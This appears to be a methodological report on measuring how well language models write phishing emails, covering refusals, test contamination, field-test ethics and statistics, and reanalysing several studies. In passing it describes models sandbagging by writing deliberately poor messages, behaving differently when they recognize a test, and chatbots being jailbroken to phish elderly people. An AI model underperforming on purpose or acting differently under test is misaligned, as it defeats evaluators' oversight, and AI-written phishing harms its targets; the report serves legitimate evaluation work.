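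The survey also did not include the attacker's research. Participants supplied accurate details, whereas an attacker has to find them and will get some wrong. A third of the participants' comments on personalization were negative, usually because a detail did not fit the participant's work. The results therefore show how much accurate information helps an attacker, but not whether a model could find it. Data collection ended in May 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

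### Refusal and inability

A model that refuses to write a phishing message may still be able to write one. Yuan and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT models because the models consistently refused at the first turn. Scoring those refusals as failed scams would have made the GPT models look like the least capable attackers in the study, even though the refusals showed only that the safeguards worked.

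Refusals also affected the models that remained in the study. About 28 percent of the Chinese conversations and 21 percent of the English ones ended in an error (own calculation), mostly because a model's safeguards intervened. The published success rates include these conversations in the total, which in effect counts them as failures. The last column below excludes these conversations (own calculation).

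| Attacker, in English | Success rate | Ended in error | Success rate without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.2% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| Grok-4 | 8.5% | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| SparkDesk 3.5 | 2.5% | 16.6% | 3.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4% | 15.1% | 1.7% |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 1.1% | 40.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.4% | 42.4% | 0.8% |

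If conversations that ended in an error are excluded, DeepSeek-R1 moves ahead of Claude. The gap between languages also narrows for Grok-4. It appears more than twice as successful in English as in Chinese, but half of its Chinese conversations ended in an error. Without the errors, its success rates are 9.7 percent in English and 7.7 percent in Chinese (own calculation).

Leaving out the errors does not fully solve the problem, because the conversations that safeguards stop may differ from the others. DeepSeek-R1's success rate would be 12.2 percent if all its stopped conversations would otherwise have failed, and 49.8 percent if all would have succeeded. The same range for Claude is 14.5 to 19.0 percent (own calculation). Because these ranges overlap, the results do not show which model is the more capable scammer.

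An evaluator should report how often the model attempted the task, how often its attempts succeeded, and how often it succeeded overall. The attempt rate reflects the model's safeguards, while the success rate among attempts is a closer measure of its capability. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) measured attempts separately from success, using one model to judge whether another was trying to persuade a simulated person. If the model refuses every request and the developer provides no version with the safeguards off, the evaluator should record capability as "not measured" rather than zero.

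A model may also comply but write a deliberately poor message. Testers can check for this by giving it a similar harmless task, such as writing a genuine appointment reminder for the same recipient. If the reminder is much better than the phishing message, unwillingness is a likely explanation.

### Contaminated and recognized tests

A model may do well because the test was in its training data, which is known as contamination. It can then repeat a message from that data, and a grader trained on the same material may score it highly. To detect this, evaluators can keep some scenarios private. A model that does much better on the public scenarios was probably trained on them. Yuan and colleagues have not released their conversations, for fear of misuse, and this should also help keep them out of training data. Contamination can also affect tests of simulated people. Li and colleagues used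 well-known studies whose findings may have been in the models' training data, so their scores could overstate how well the models would predict people's behavior in new situations.

Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Yuan and colleagues told their attackers that the scam was a simulation for security research. Even without being told, a model might guess this from placeholders or an implausible story. Evaluators can search the transcripts for signs that the model recognized the test, and report the results with and without those conversations.

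A victim model that expects a scam will be warier than a person in the middle of a working day. AREG instructs its victim model to play a savvy consumer. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, every caller was a scammer, so a victim that distrusted everyone would have scored perfectly. A test could detect this blanket distrust by including honest callers and counting how often the victim turns them away.

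### Measurements and demonstrations

Journalists sometimes test chatbots too, and their results can look like measurements. In 2025, Reuters and the phishing researcher Fred Heiding tested nine phishing emails, written by five chatbots, on 108 older American volunteers. About 11 percent clicked, according to Carrier Management (2025). Two emails by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude drew clicks.

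These results can't be used to rank the chatbots. The reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people, according to the Reuters report *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, so a chatbot's result depended partly on which of its emails they chose. Only about 12 people clicked (own calculation), too few to compare five chatbots.

The demonstration shows that widely available chatbots would write phishing emails that some people click, which is reason enough for a developer to examine its safeguards. To compare the chatbots, the reporters would have needed to give each one the same tasks, count refusals, include a baseline, and test either every email or a random sample.

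### Checking a cheap test against people

A cheap test is useful for comparing models if it ranks them in roughly the same order as a field test does. An evaluator can check this in five steps:

1. Choose the models before seeing any results, and include several of similar ability.
2. Have each model write messages for the same tasks, and use the same messages in both tests.
3. Rank the models by each test.
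4. Calculate the agreement between the rankings, and report it with the number of models.
5. Repeat the calculation without the weakest model, since one very poor model can make the agreement look better than it is.

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which Sakhawat and Sadab also used:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a cheap test ranks six models from 1 to 6, and a field test ranks the same models 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 and 6. Four models differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 0.89. Only 12 of the 720 possible orderings would agree this well or better, so this would happen by luck 1.7 percent of the time. With four models, even perfect agreement would happen by luck about 4 percent of the time (own calculations).

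The field ranking is uncertain, especially when two models have similar click rates. Six models would need about 8,100 recipients, based on the roughly 1,350 per group calculated earlier (own calculation). The evaluator can show the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the field results, recalculating the correlation each time and reporting the range.

Sakhawat and Sadab, Yuan and colleagues, and Francia and colleagues all left out this comparison with a field test. Even a good match would only justify using the cheap test to rank models, not to predict click rates. The evaluator would also have to repeat the comparison after changing the grader, the simulated target or the survey. Even before making the comparison, evaluators can use a cheap test to help decide which models to field-test first. But a low score should not exempt a model from field testing, because the cheap test may miss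 what works on people.

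## Designing a test on real recipients

In a field test, the evaluator sends harmless imitation attacks to people's ordinary inboxes and counts how many fall for them. Because this deceives people, usually without their full agreement, the evaluator needs approval first. The evaluator then recruits participants, chooses comparison groups, assigns participants to them at random, sends the messages, logs the responses, debriefs participants and deletes the data.

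Two studies made very different choices about consent. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen et al., 2026), the journal version of their Harvard-led 2024 experiment, tested 101 volunteers. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al.) tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, during compulsory security training.

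### Approval

An ethics board approved the Harvard-led study. European institutions commonly lack such a board, and neither institution behind the Braunschweig study had one. The researchers instead got approval from the university's administration, its personnel council (an elected body that represents staff) and the data protection officers of both institutions. A company without an ethics board could do the same, and its approvers should include someone who represents the recipients.

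*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012) sets out four principles for computer systems research that could harm people. The first three come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to medical and behavioral research. The last column shows how each principle applies to phishing.

| Principle | What researchers should do | In a phishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide whether to take part | Seek consent, or justify going without it |
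| Beneficence | Avoid harm, and weigh remaining risks against benefits | Store no passwords and remove distressing messages |
| Justice | Choose participants fairly and share the burden | Don't test junior staff just because they are easy to reach |
| Respect for law and public interest | Obey the law, be open about methods and answer for the results | Check privacy and fraud law, and publish the design |

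*The Menlo Report* also lists the conditions under which an American ethics board can waive consent. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and participants should learn more afterward where appropriate. A phishing test can often meet the impracticability condition, because people who know exactly what is coming will behave differently, but whether it meets the others depends on its design.

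Dittrich and Kenneally single out phishing as a difficult case. A researcher might ask to skip the debriefing as well as consent, arguing that learning about the deception would hurt people more than a real attack. That argument is weak in a workplace, where recipients will probably hear about the test from colleagues anyway.

### Two models of consent

The Harvard-led team recruited volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. People gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing or say that they would track clicks. They explained everything afterward, and no participant complained.

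Recruiting volunteers lets people decline to take part, but it affects the result. Volunteers who expect emails about their interests have less reason to distrust one. They had also supplied details that helped the software find the right person online, and a criminal would have had to discover those details. The click rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in an ordinary workplace, and the test may overstate the advantage of tailoring emails.

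In Braunschweig, nobody could opt out of the training, and the researchers did not seek consent for the experiment they ran as part of it. This gave them a much broader sample, including people who would never volunteer. Czybik and colleagues argue that the experiment added little risk, because the university would have sent phishing emails anyway and because they checked every email before sending it, removing four. But the first argument covers only the generic emails, because ordinary training does not involve searching the web for information about thousands of employees and having a model write a profile of each one. Staff could not refuse the profiling either.

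Staff could not withdraw afterward because the researchers could not tell which records to delete. The personnel council had required that nobody be able to link a click to a person, so that no manager could punish an employee for clicking. Czybik and colleagues put anonymity first, but warn others not to treat their design as a general template. According to *The Menlo Report*, ethics boards that waive consent often do let participants have their data destroyed once they learn about the study.

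Evaluators can avoid part of this conflict. Each link in the Braunschweig emails contained a random code. An evaluator who uses such codes can destroy the list that matches them to addresses after sending the emails, and recipients can still delete their record by entering their code on an anonymous web form. Recipients who have deleted the email can't do this because they no longer have the code.

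Asking for consent can also make a test more acceptable. In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025) asked 793 people to judge a planned phishing campaign at an imaginary company. Participants found it more acceptable if employees had consented beforehand, and less acceptable if clicking could lead to a formal interview or dismissal.

The best compromise is probably to ask staff months ahead whether they agree to unannounced tests that may use public information about them. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* encourages researchers, where appropriate, to seek consent to some deception in advance. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the evaluator should report how many refused.

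### Stress

*Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch et al., 2024) surveyed employees of a manufacturing company just after a simulated phishing attack. On a scale from 1 to 10, self-rated stress averaged 5.40 among the 309 who had clicked and 3.39 among the 99 who had reported the email. Those who clicked were also less confident about recognizing and handling phishing.

This gap does not show that clicking caused much stress. The people who clicked were about as stressed as on an average working day, which they rated at 5.50. Those who reported the email were well below their usual 4.81, perhaps because they were pleased to have caught it. When asked directly, people who clicked said they felt only slightly more stressed than before. But only 5.4 percent of the employees who clicked or reported took part in the survey, and the most upset may have stayed away. One respondent described feeling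 worthless within the company.

Evaluators should therefore expect most people to cope well and a few to take it badly. The page that opens after a click should explain that the message was a test, that no manager will learn who clicked, and whom to contact with concerns. Some topics are too cruel to use in a test. Schwab and colleagues report that Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper company, caused a public outcry when it sent staff fake bonus offers after years of layoffs and pay cuts.

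### Four comparison groups

A good test separates two questions: whether tailoring helps, and whether a model writes better or worse than a person. This takes four groups.

| | Written by a person | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Generic** | The ordinary phishing people already receive | Bulk phishing with a model's help |
| **Tailored** | A skilled attacker's spear phishing | Automated spear phishing |

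Comparing groups within a row shows the effect of the author, and comparing groups within a column shows the effect of tailoring. An evaluator with only the top left and bottom right groups can't tell whether the author or the tailoring caused a difference.

The Harvard-led study did not test a generic email written by a model. Its fourth group received tailored emails that a model wrote and people could correct. The experts' emails offered much the same research project to everyone, while the model drew on each person's work. Similar click rates for the experts' and the model's emails would therefore not show that a model matches an expert who tailors emails equally closely.

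The Braunschweig study had all four groups. A security researcher wrote 100 tailored emails, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The researcher used the same kind of public information as the models, which makes the comparison fairer. With an hour for each email, the researcher would probably have written better ones, so a human baseline means little unless the evaluator also reports the time allowed.

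Each generic group in Braunschweig received only one email. The human-written email was about a password and the model-written one invited recipients to a survey, so a difference in their results could come from the subject rather than the author. Sending each group several emails on matching subjects would reduce this problem.

### Random assignment

Random assignment makes groups alike, on average, in everything except the message. Czybik and colleagues could not fully randomize because they found no public information about 3,731 employees and could send them only generic emails. These employees may also differ from the others in their jobs or email habits. Tailored emails written by models drew 2.6 times as many clicks per delivered message as all the generic emails, but only 1.8 times as many as the generic emails sent to employees with public information (own calculation). The second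 comparison is fairer, and it was possible because the researchers had randomly assigned 600 of those employees to generic emails.

Colleagues can also spoil a test by warning each other. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry. The researchers assigned whole work units to the same group to limit this problem, but one division posted an online notice that the first phishing email was fake, and employees who had not received the email saw the notice too. The paper gives results with and without that division.

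Assigning whole units requires more people, because colleagues tend to behave alike:

increase in sample size = 1 + (people per unit − 1) × similarity within units

Similarity here means the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all behave identically. With 60 people per unit and a similarity of 0.02, assigning whole units requires about 2.2 times as many people as assigning individuals (own calculation). For a test that lasts a few hours, assigning individuals within each department is usually better. For one that lasts weeks, assigning whole units may be worth the larger sample.

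### How many recipients

The number of people needed depends mainly on the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. For two groups of equal size:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the click rates expected in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the groups do not really differ, the test will wrongly find a difference 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test will detect a real difference of the expected size 80 percent of the time. The first bracket squared is about 7.85. Distinguishing a click rate of 12 percent from one of 54 percent therefore requires 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.2484) ÷ 0.1764, or about 16 people per group.

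| Click rates to tell apart | p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) | (p₁ − p₂)² | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 54% | 0.3540 | 0.1764 | about 16 |
| 54% and 64% | 0.4788 | 0.0100 | about 375 |
| 4% and 5% | 0.0859 | 0.0001 | about 6,700 |

These figures are original calculations. The first row uses the Harvard-led study's click rates for generic and fully automated emails. With about 25 people per group, that study was large enough to detect such a wide gap but far too small to tell whether a model was ten percentage points better or worse than an expert.

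The formula gives a minimum. It is less accurate for very small groups, where a standard correction raises the 16 to a little over 20. An evaluator who divides the 5 percent significance level among three main comparisons needs about a third more people per group. If only 89.5 percent of emails arrive, as in Braunschweig, the 6,700 becomes about 7,500 (own calculations).

### Preregistration and confidence intervals

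Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, main outcome, sample size and analysis before collecting data. Without it, an evaluator can measure many outcomes and report only the most striking. If there are no real effects and five independent outcomes are each tested at the 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 23 percent (own calculation). The evaluator should also record in advance which recipients the analysis will exclude, and why.

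Evaluators can still change a preregistered plan if they disclose the change. Schwab and colleagues predicted that more severe consequences for clicking would make a campaign less acceptable. They later realized they had no clear ranking of severity, so they reworded the hypothesis and explained the change in a footnote. A public plan could alert recipients to a phishing test, so the evaluator should keep it sealed until the debriefing.

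A confidence interval shows how precise a result is. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 percent of their 95 percent intervals would contain the true value. In the Harvard-led study, the automated emails and the experts' emails had almost the same click rate. But the interval for the difference runs from about 28 percentage points in the experts' favor to 27 in the model's (own calculation), so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

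### Delivery and its biases

Advance warning probably lowers click rates. A week before the first test email, staff in Braunschweig were told to expect phishing training and to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues therefore consider their click rates a lower bound. They cite the Dutch experiment, in which informing employees about phishing cut the share who clicked by seven percentage points. But those employees did not know a test was coming, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the effect of announcing one.

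A warning can also distort the comparison between groups. In Braunschweig, the human-written generic email closely resembled those from earlier training, so the warning may have made staff more suspicious of it than of a personal invitation. If so, the warning could have exaggerated the benefit of tailoring even while lowering every click rate.

Whitelisting, which means telling the spam filter to let the test emails through, removes a defense that real attackers face. It is useful for measuring how people respond, because a blocked email would otherwise look like one that a careful person ignored. To estimate what an attacker would achieve, the evaluator should also send the messages to spare accounts behind the normal filter:

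clicks per message sent = share that reach the inbox × click rate among those messages

In Braunschweig, the normal filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails, so whitelisting probably made little difference at first. In a longer campaign, the filter could have learned to block the repeated sender names. In the Harvard-led study, some mail programs blocked the generic email, which was taken from real spam, so the researchers toned it down until it got through. The original would have reached fewer people, so the real advantage of tailored emails per message sent may be larger than the experiment suggests.

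Undelivered emails bias a comparison when they are more common in one group than another. In Braunschweig, 96 percent of the models' tailored emails arrived, but only 80 percent of the model's generic ones. The published click rate of 10.0 percent for the tailored emails is based on all emails sent, while the rates for the generic emails are based only on those delivered. On delivered emails alone, the tailored rate is 10.4 percent (own calculation). Evaluators should report the numbers sent, delivered and clicked for every group. Even a delivered email may go unseen if the recipient is on vacation or has stopped using the account.

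Formatting can also affect click rates. In the Harvard-led study, an error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Recipients clicked in 72 percent of those and about 38 percent of the others (own calculation). With so few emails, the difference could be due to chance, but the error may have made the human baseline look stronger than it was. A trial run in the mail programs that recipients use would catch such errors.

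### Logging and debriefing

Giving each recipient a unique link lets evaluators count each person once and record when they clicked. Security software sometimes opens links to inspect them, which can look like a click. Evaluators can measure how often this happens by sending some of the emails to accounts that nobody reads. They should also count reports made by phone or in person. Schöps and colleagues counted only reports made with a button in the mail program.

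The evaluator should debrief everyone, including people who did not click. The debriefing should explain the deception and its purpose, what data the evaluator holds, and how to ask questions or withdraw. Baillon and colleagues debriefed everyone one day after the final email. In Braunschweig, people who clicked learned immediately that the email was a test, and because the emails continued for two weeks, those people had time to warn colleagues. Sending all the emails within a short period, with the groups in random order, reduces this problem.

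### Deleting data and publishing results

The evaluator should set a deletion date before the test begins. *The Menlo Report* says researchers may keep identifiable records for a reasonable period so that others can check the results, but should then destroy them. The Braunschweig plan called for deleting email addresses and personal profiles at the end of the study. The evaluator can keep anonymous totals for each group.

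Publishing everything would make a study easier to repeat, but also easier to misuse. Heiding and colleagues withheld their code and final prompt. Czybik and colleagues also withheld their code, but offer it to security institutions and academic collaborators after an ethical review. They published their prompts so that others could assess the work, which weakens the protection because someone could misuse the prompts without the code.

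Readers can judge most of a test without seeing the messages if they have the numbers for each group, the method of assignment, the model versions, the dates, the time human writers spent and a general description of the messages. Reviewers who need the full messages can read them under a confidentiality agreement.

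## What the email field tests found

Two field tests have compared tailored emails written by language models with emails written by people, and their results seem to conflict. In the Harvard-led study, 54 percent of recipients clicked links in fully automated emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts. In the Braunschweig study, about 10 percent clicked links in automated emails, compared with 24 percent for emails written by a security researcher. Much of the difference comes from the studies using different recipients and models, and some comes from small samples.

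### The Harvard-led test

Heiding and colleagues published their results in February 2026 but tested models from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web to build a profile of each volunteer, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. The researchers judged 88 percent of the profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8 percent described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4 percent described somebody else.

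| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated, with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The intervals are original calculations, as are the counts in every row except the experts', which follow from the published percentages.

The paper says the automated emails performed "on par" with the experts'. To see how well the data support this, we can calculate the margin of error for the difference between two groups:

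margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the click rates and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For the automated and expert emails, the square root is 0.141, so the margin is about 28 percentage points (own calculation). Applying this margin to the observed difference of 0.3 points gives the wide interval reported earlier. The study did not find a difference, but it was too small to rule out a large one. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would require about 190 people per group (own calculation).

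The automated emails' advantage over the generic email is much better supported, at 42 percentage points with an interval from about 20 to 65 (own calculation). Recipients' answers to follow-up questions also support it. About 40 percent of those who received automated emails and answered said that personalization made them trust the message, compared with about 20 percent for the experts' email and none for the generic one. These percentages are rough because the researchers sorted the answers together rather than independently.

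The link fault described earlier, which affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, makes the comparison with experts weaker still. The model's position depends on which expert emails we count:

| Expert emails counted | Experts' click rate | Automated emails' lead |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 54% | 0 points |
| The 13 with a correct link | 38% | 15 points |
| The 11 with the fault | 73% | −19 points |

These leads are original calculations. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the oversized link was easier to notice, or that the mistake made the email look more human. The gap between the two sets of expert emails could also be luck, since one this large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time (own calculation, Fisher's exact test). The 13 correct emails are the fairer baseline because they are what the experts meant to send. But 13 people are too few to show that the model was better. The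 interval for its 15-point lead runs from 17 points behind to 48 points ahead (own calculation).

Human editing made no visible difference. Both automated groups produced 14 clicks, and the edited group's click rate was higher only because it had one fewer person. But the editing was light, since the researchers changed the text of 48 percent of the emails and three-quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could add by working on each message.

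We can't measure how fast models improved by comparing these results with the 2023 experiment, because the participants and messages differed and the 2023 emails were not tailored to individuals. In 2023, GPT-4 alone had a click rate of 30 percent and the hand-written V-Triad emails had 69 percent, counting everyone in each group. That 39-point gap had disappeared by the second experiment, but only about 24 points of the change came from the model's higher rate. The other 15 came from a lower rate for the human-written emails (own calculation).

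The researchers themselves judged that 71 percent of the automated emails needed no changes, up from 25 percent in 2023. But the 2023 sample may have been only four emails, since all of that year's percentages are multiples of 25.

### The Braunschweig test

Czybik and colleagues used much smaller models, which they ran on their own hardware. A model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) extracted information from web pages, and models with 14 billion parameters wrote the profiles and emails. The search started with only each employee's email address.

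According to the paper, tailoring "almost triples" the click rate, which was 10.0 percent for the models' tailored emails, 3.7 percent for the generic email written by a model and 4.1 percent for the generic email written by a person. With the detailed results, readers can recalculate every rate from delivered emails and separate employees with public information from those without.

| Email | Recipients | Clicks / delivered | Click rate |
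|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, by models | With public information | 330 / 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored, by a person | With public information | 24 / 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | With public information | 18 / 264 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by a person | With public information | 14 / 283 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by a model | Without public information | 47 / 1,471 | 3.2% |
| Generic, by a person | Without public information | 65 / 1,635 | 4.0% |

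The headline comparison has two faults. The first, described earlier, is that it mixes sent and delivered emails. Correcting this slightly raises the advantage of tailored emails over all the generic emails, from 2.5 times to 2.6 times (own calculation).

The second fault matters more. All the tailored emails went to employees with public information about them, but 85 percent of the delivered generic emails went to employees without any (own calculation). The click rate for generic emails was 3.6 percent among employees without public information and 5.9 percent among those with it (own calculation). Some of the generic emails may not have been read, because the researchers had guessed some addresses by combining common names, and an account can accept an email even if nobody uses it. Only 83 percent of the generic emails sent to people without public information arrived, compared with 91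 percent for the others (own calculation).

Among employees about whom public information was available, the models' tailored emails drew 1.5 times as many clicks as the generic email written by a model and 2.1 times as many as the generic email written by a person (own calculation).

This comparison is fairer but less precise, because the two generic groups produced only 32 clicks in total. The ratio of 1.5 has an interval from 0.96 to 2.4, so the data don't quite rule out that tailoring made no difference. The ratio of 2.1 has an interval from 1.2 to 3.5. Combining the two generic groups gives a ratio of 1.8, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.5 (own calculations). Tailoring by these small models therefore probably helped, but by less than the paper claims.

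The paper also gives a more exact figure, a 2.74-fold increase, and in one place applies it to employees with public information. That figure matches the ratio obtained by comparing clicks on all tailored emails, including the researcher's, with clicks on all generic ones (own calculation). It therefore wrongly attributes clicks on the researcher's emails to the models.

The researcher's tailored emails drew 2.3 times as many clicks as the models', with an interval from 1.6 to 3.4 (own calculation). Both used the same kind of sources and the same invented senders, so this is good evidence that the researcher wrote better emails than these models. But only one researcher was tested, and another might have done much better or worse. Czybik and colleagues treat the 24.2 percent as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, but a better model could surpass it, since the researcher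 spent only seven minutes on each email.

### Why the best-documented employees clicked least

Czybik and colleagues divided employees into three groups by the length of the profile the model had written about them. They expected more public information to make the emails more convincing, but the emails were less convincing for employees with longer profiles. The generic column below combines emails written by a model and by a person. That column and the last one are this report's own calculations.

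| Profile length | Tailored, by models | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

One possible explanation is that people with long profiles, who may include many senior academics, are more careful with email. If so, they should also have clicked less often in the generic emails, but they clicked at the same rate as people with short profiles. This suggests instead that something was wrong with the emails, though the evidence is weak because each group's rate for generic emails is based on just 10 clicks.

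Czybik and colleagues blame the way the models handled information. The models repeated facts closely when they had only a few, but paraphrased, dropped details and drifted from the subject when they had more. The researchers measured this by comparing the words in the source text, the profile and the email.

The measurements support the first step better than the second. Long profiles shared noticeably fewer words with their sources than short ones did. But the typical email reused 17 percent of the words in a long profile and 18 percent of those in a short or medium one, a difference that seems too small to halve the click rate. Short and medium profiles also differed in how closely they followed their sources, yet their click rates were almost the same. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

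Errors may have mattered more than vagueness. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, wrong or vague details raised suspicion, even though the participants had supplied the facts themselves. The Braunschweig models had to find the facts, and sometimes confused people with similar names. A longer profile is more likely to contain a mistake that its subject would spot at once. An evaluator could test whether errors reduce clicks by having someone check a random sample of emails before sending, then comparing click rates for the accurate and inaccurate ones.

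Czybik and colleagues conclude that having a lot of public information about oneself is not necessarily a weakness in itself. That may hold only for small models, since a better model might make good use of a long profile, so employers should not assume that their most visible staff are safe.

### Why the click rates differ fivefold

The automated emails drew 5.2 times as many clicks per recipient in the Harvard-led study as in the Braunschweig study (own calculation). Several differences between the studies favored a higher click rate in the Harvard-led one.

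| | Harvard-led study | Braunschweig study |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Volunteers expecting targeted marketing emails | Staff told to expect phishing training and delete anything suspicious |
| Starting information | Affiliation and field of work | Email address |
| Web search | Continued until the tool had enough information | First five results |
| Writing model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model |

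The click rates for generic emails give a rough idea of how much the recipients and setting mattered. They were 11.5 percent in the Harvard-led study and 5.9 percent among Braunschweig staff with public information. If the recipients and setting affected tailored emails as much as generic ones, they would account for a factor of about 2.0 in the difference between the tailored click rates, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for the better model and better information (own calculation). This split is only a guide, because the Harvard-led figure is based on three clicks and the two studies used different generic emails.

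The two studies seem to disagree much less when each is compared with its own generic emails. Automated tailoring multiplied clicks by 4.7 in the Harvard-led study and by 1.8 in Braunschweig. The first ratio has an interval from 1.5 to 14, so the two are statistically compatible. The ratios for human-written emails were even closer, at 4.7 and 4.1 (own calculations). On this reading, people did about equally well in both studies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly matched them, and the smaller models did worse. This fits what we would expect of the models. However, the human-written emails in the Harvard-led study were not individually tailored.

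Click rates from different workplaces are a poor way to compare attacks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports an average click rate of 12.5 percent for 192,840 ordinary test emails sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. That is higher than the rate for the Braunschweig models' tailored emails, but the difference is not evidence that old templates work better than tailoring. Employees also differ in how likely they are to click. Those who had clicked in one test had a 20 percent chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9 percent for those who had not, so a few more habitual clickers can raise a group's rate whatever the message.

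The ratio is a better starting point than the click rate for evaluators who want to apply these results elsewhere. If 4 percent of a company's staff click in generic phishing emails, the combined Braunschweig ratio suggests that about 7 percent would click in emails tailored by similar models (range 5 to 10 percent, own calculation). The range covers only the statistical uncertainty in the ratio, and does not allow for a better model or for staff who respond differently to tailoring.

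### Large tests without individual tailoring

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails written by a communications professional, in a test on 9,129 employees of an American university. The emails were not tailored to each person. They appeared to come from inside the university, as they would if an attacker had taken over an employee's account. GPT-4 and the professional each wrote one email on each of three subjects.

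| Subject | Click rate, professional | Click rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Upcoming event | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All | 10.9% | 12.2% |

GPT-4's overall lead is 1.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from 0.1 points behind to 2.5 points ahead (own calculation). The paper marks this lead as statistically significant, but its test statistic of 1.84 gives a p-value of about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test, just above the standard 0.05 cutoff (own calculation). The whole lead comes from the email about the event. Without that email, the click rates are 13.1 percent for the professional and 13.0 percent for GPT-4 (own calculation).

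With groups this large, the study provides much stronger evidence than the Harvard-led study that a model can match a person, but on a narrower task. The researchers chose the subjects, gave GPT-4 and the professional the same instructions, and then adjusted the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalization and urgency. This isolates the effect of the wording, but removes any advantage the professional might have gained by choosing a better approach.

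An email's subject affected clicks far more than its author did. The supervisor's request drew 4.6 times as many clicks as the job offer, while GPT-4's overall rate was only 1.1 times the professional's (own calculation). An evaluator who compares two models using emails on different subjects could easily mistake the subject's effect for a difference in ability.

Bethany and colleagues also found that 4.8 percent of the professional's emails and 5.4 percent of GPT-4's led the recipient to enter data on the linked page. The Harvard-led and Braunschweig studies did not measure data entry.

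In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested model-written emails alongside ordinary phishing and emails containing QR codes. According to Czybik and colleagues, the emails went to 36,699 recipients and click rates exceeded 30 percent, particularly in smaller companies. In some cases the model-written emails did better than traditional ones. A rate of 30 percent for untailored email is about three times the rate for tailored emails in Braunschweig, which again shows how much click rates depend on the workplace.

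### Tests of newer models

In 2025, Reuters and Fred Heiding ran the closest thing to a field test of more recent models, on older Americans. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that the 108 volunteers received 268 emails and clicked in 12, or 4.5 percent (own calculation). The widely reported 11 percent is the share of volunteers who clicked at least once, and most of them received more than one email.

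For comparison, Carrier Management mentions that 5.8 percent of the test emails sent by clients of Proofpoint, a security company, fooled their recipients. The chatbots' emails appear to have done almost twice as well if we use the 11 percent figure, but slightly worse if we count per email, as Proofpoint's figure does. Neither comparison is fair, because Proofpoint's figure comes from employees and the chatbot test included no generic or human-written emails to compare against.

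The counts are also too small to rank the chatbots. Meta AI's emails drew 8 clicks from 91 sent, Grok's drew 3 from 83, and Claude's drew 1 from 22, while the 33 from ChatGPT and 40 from DeepSeek drew none. If ChatGPT's true click rate were 5 percent, 33 emails would still draw no clicks about 18 percent of the time (own calculation). Heiding and Lermen think the test may understate the danger, because people who had joined a study about emails and received several within days may have been more cautious than usual.

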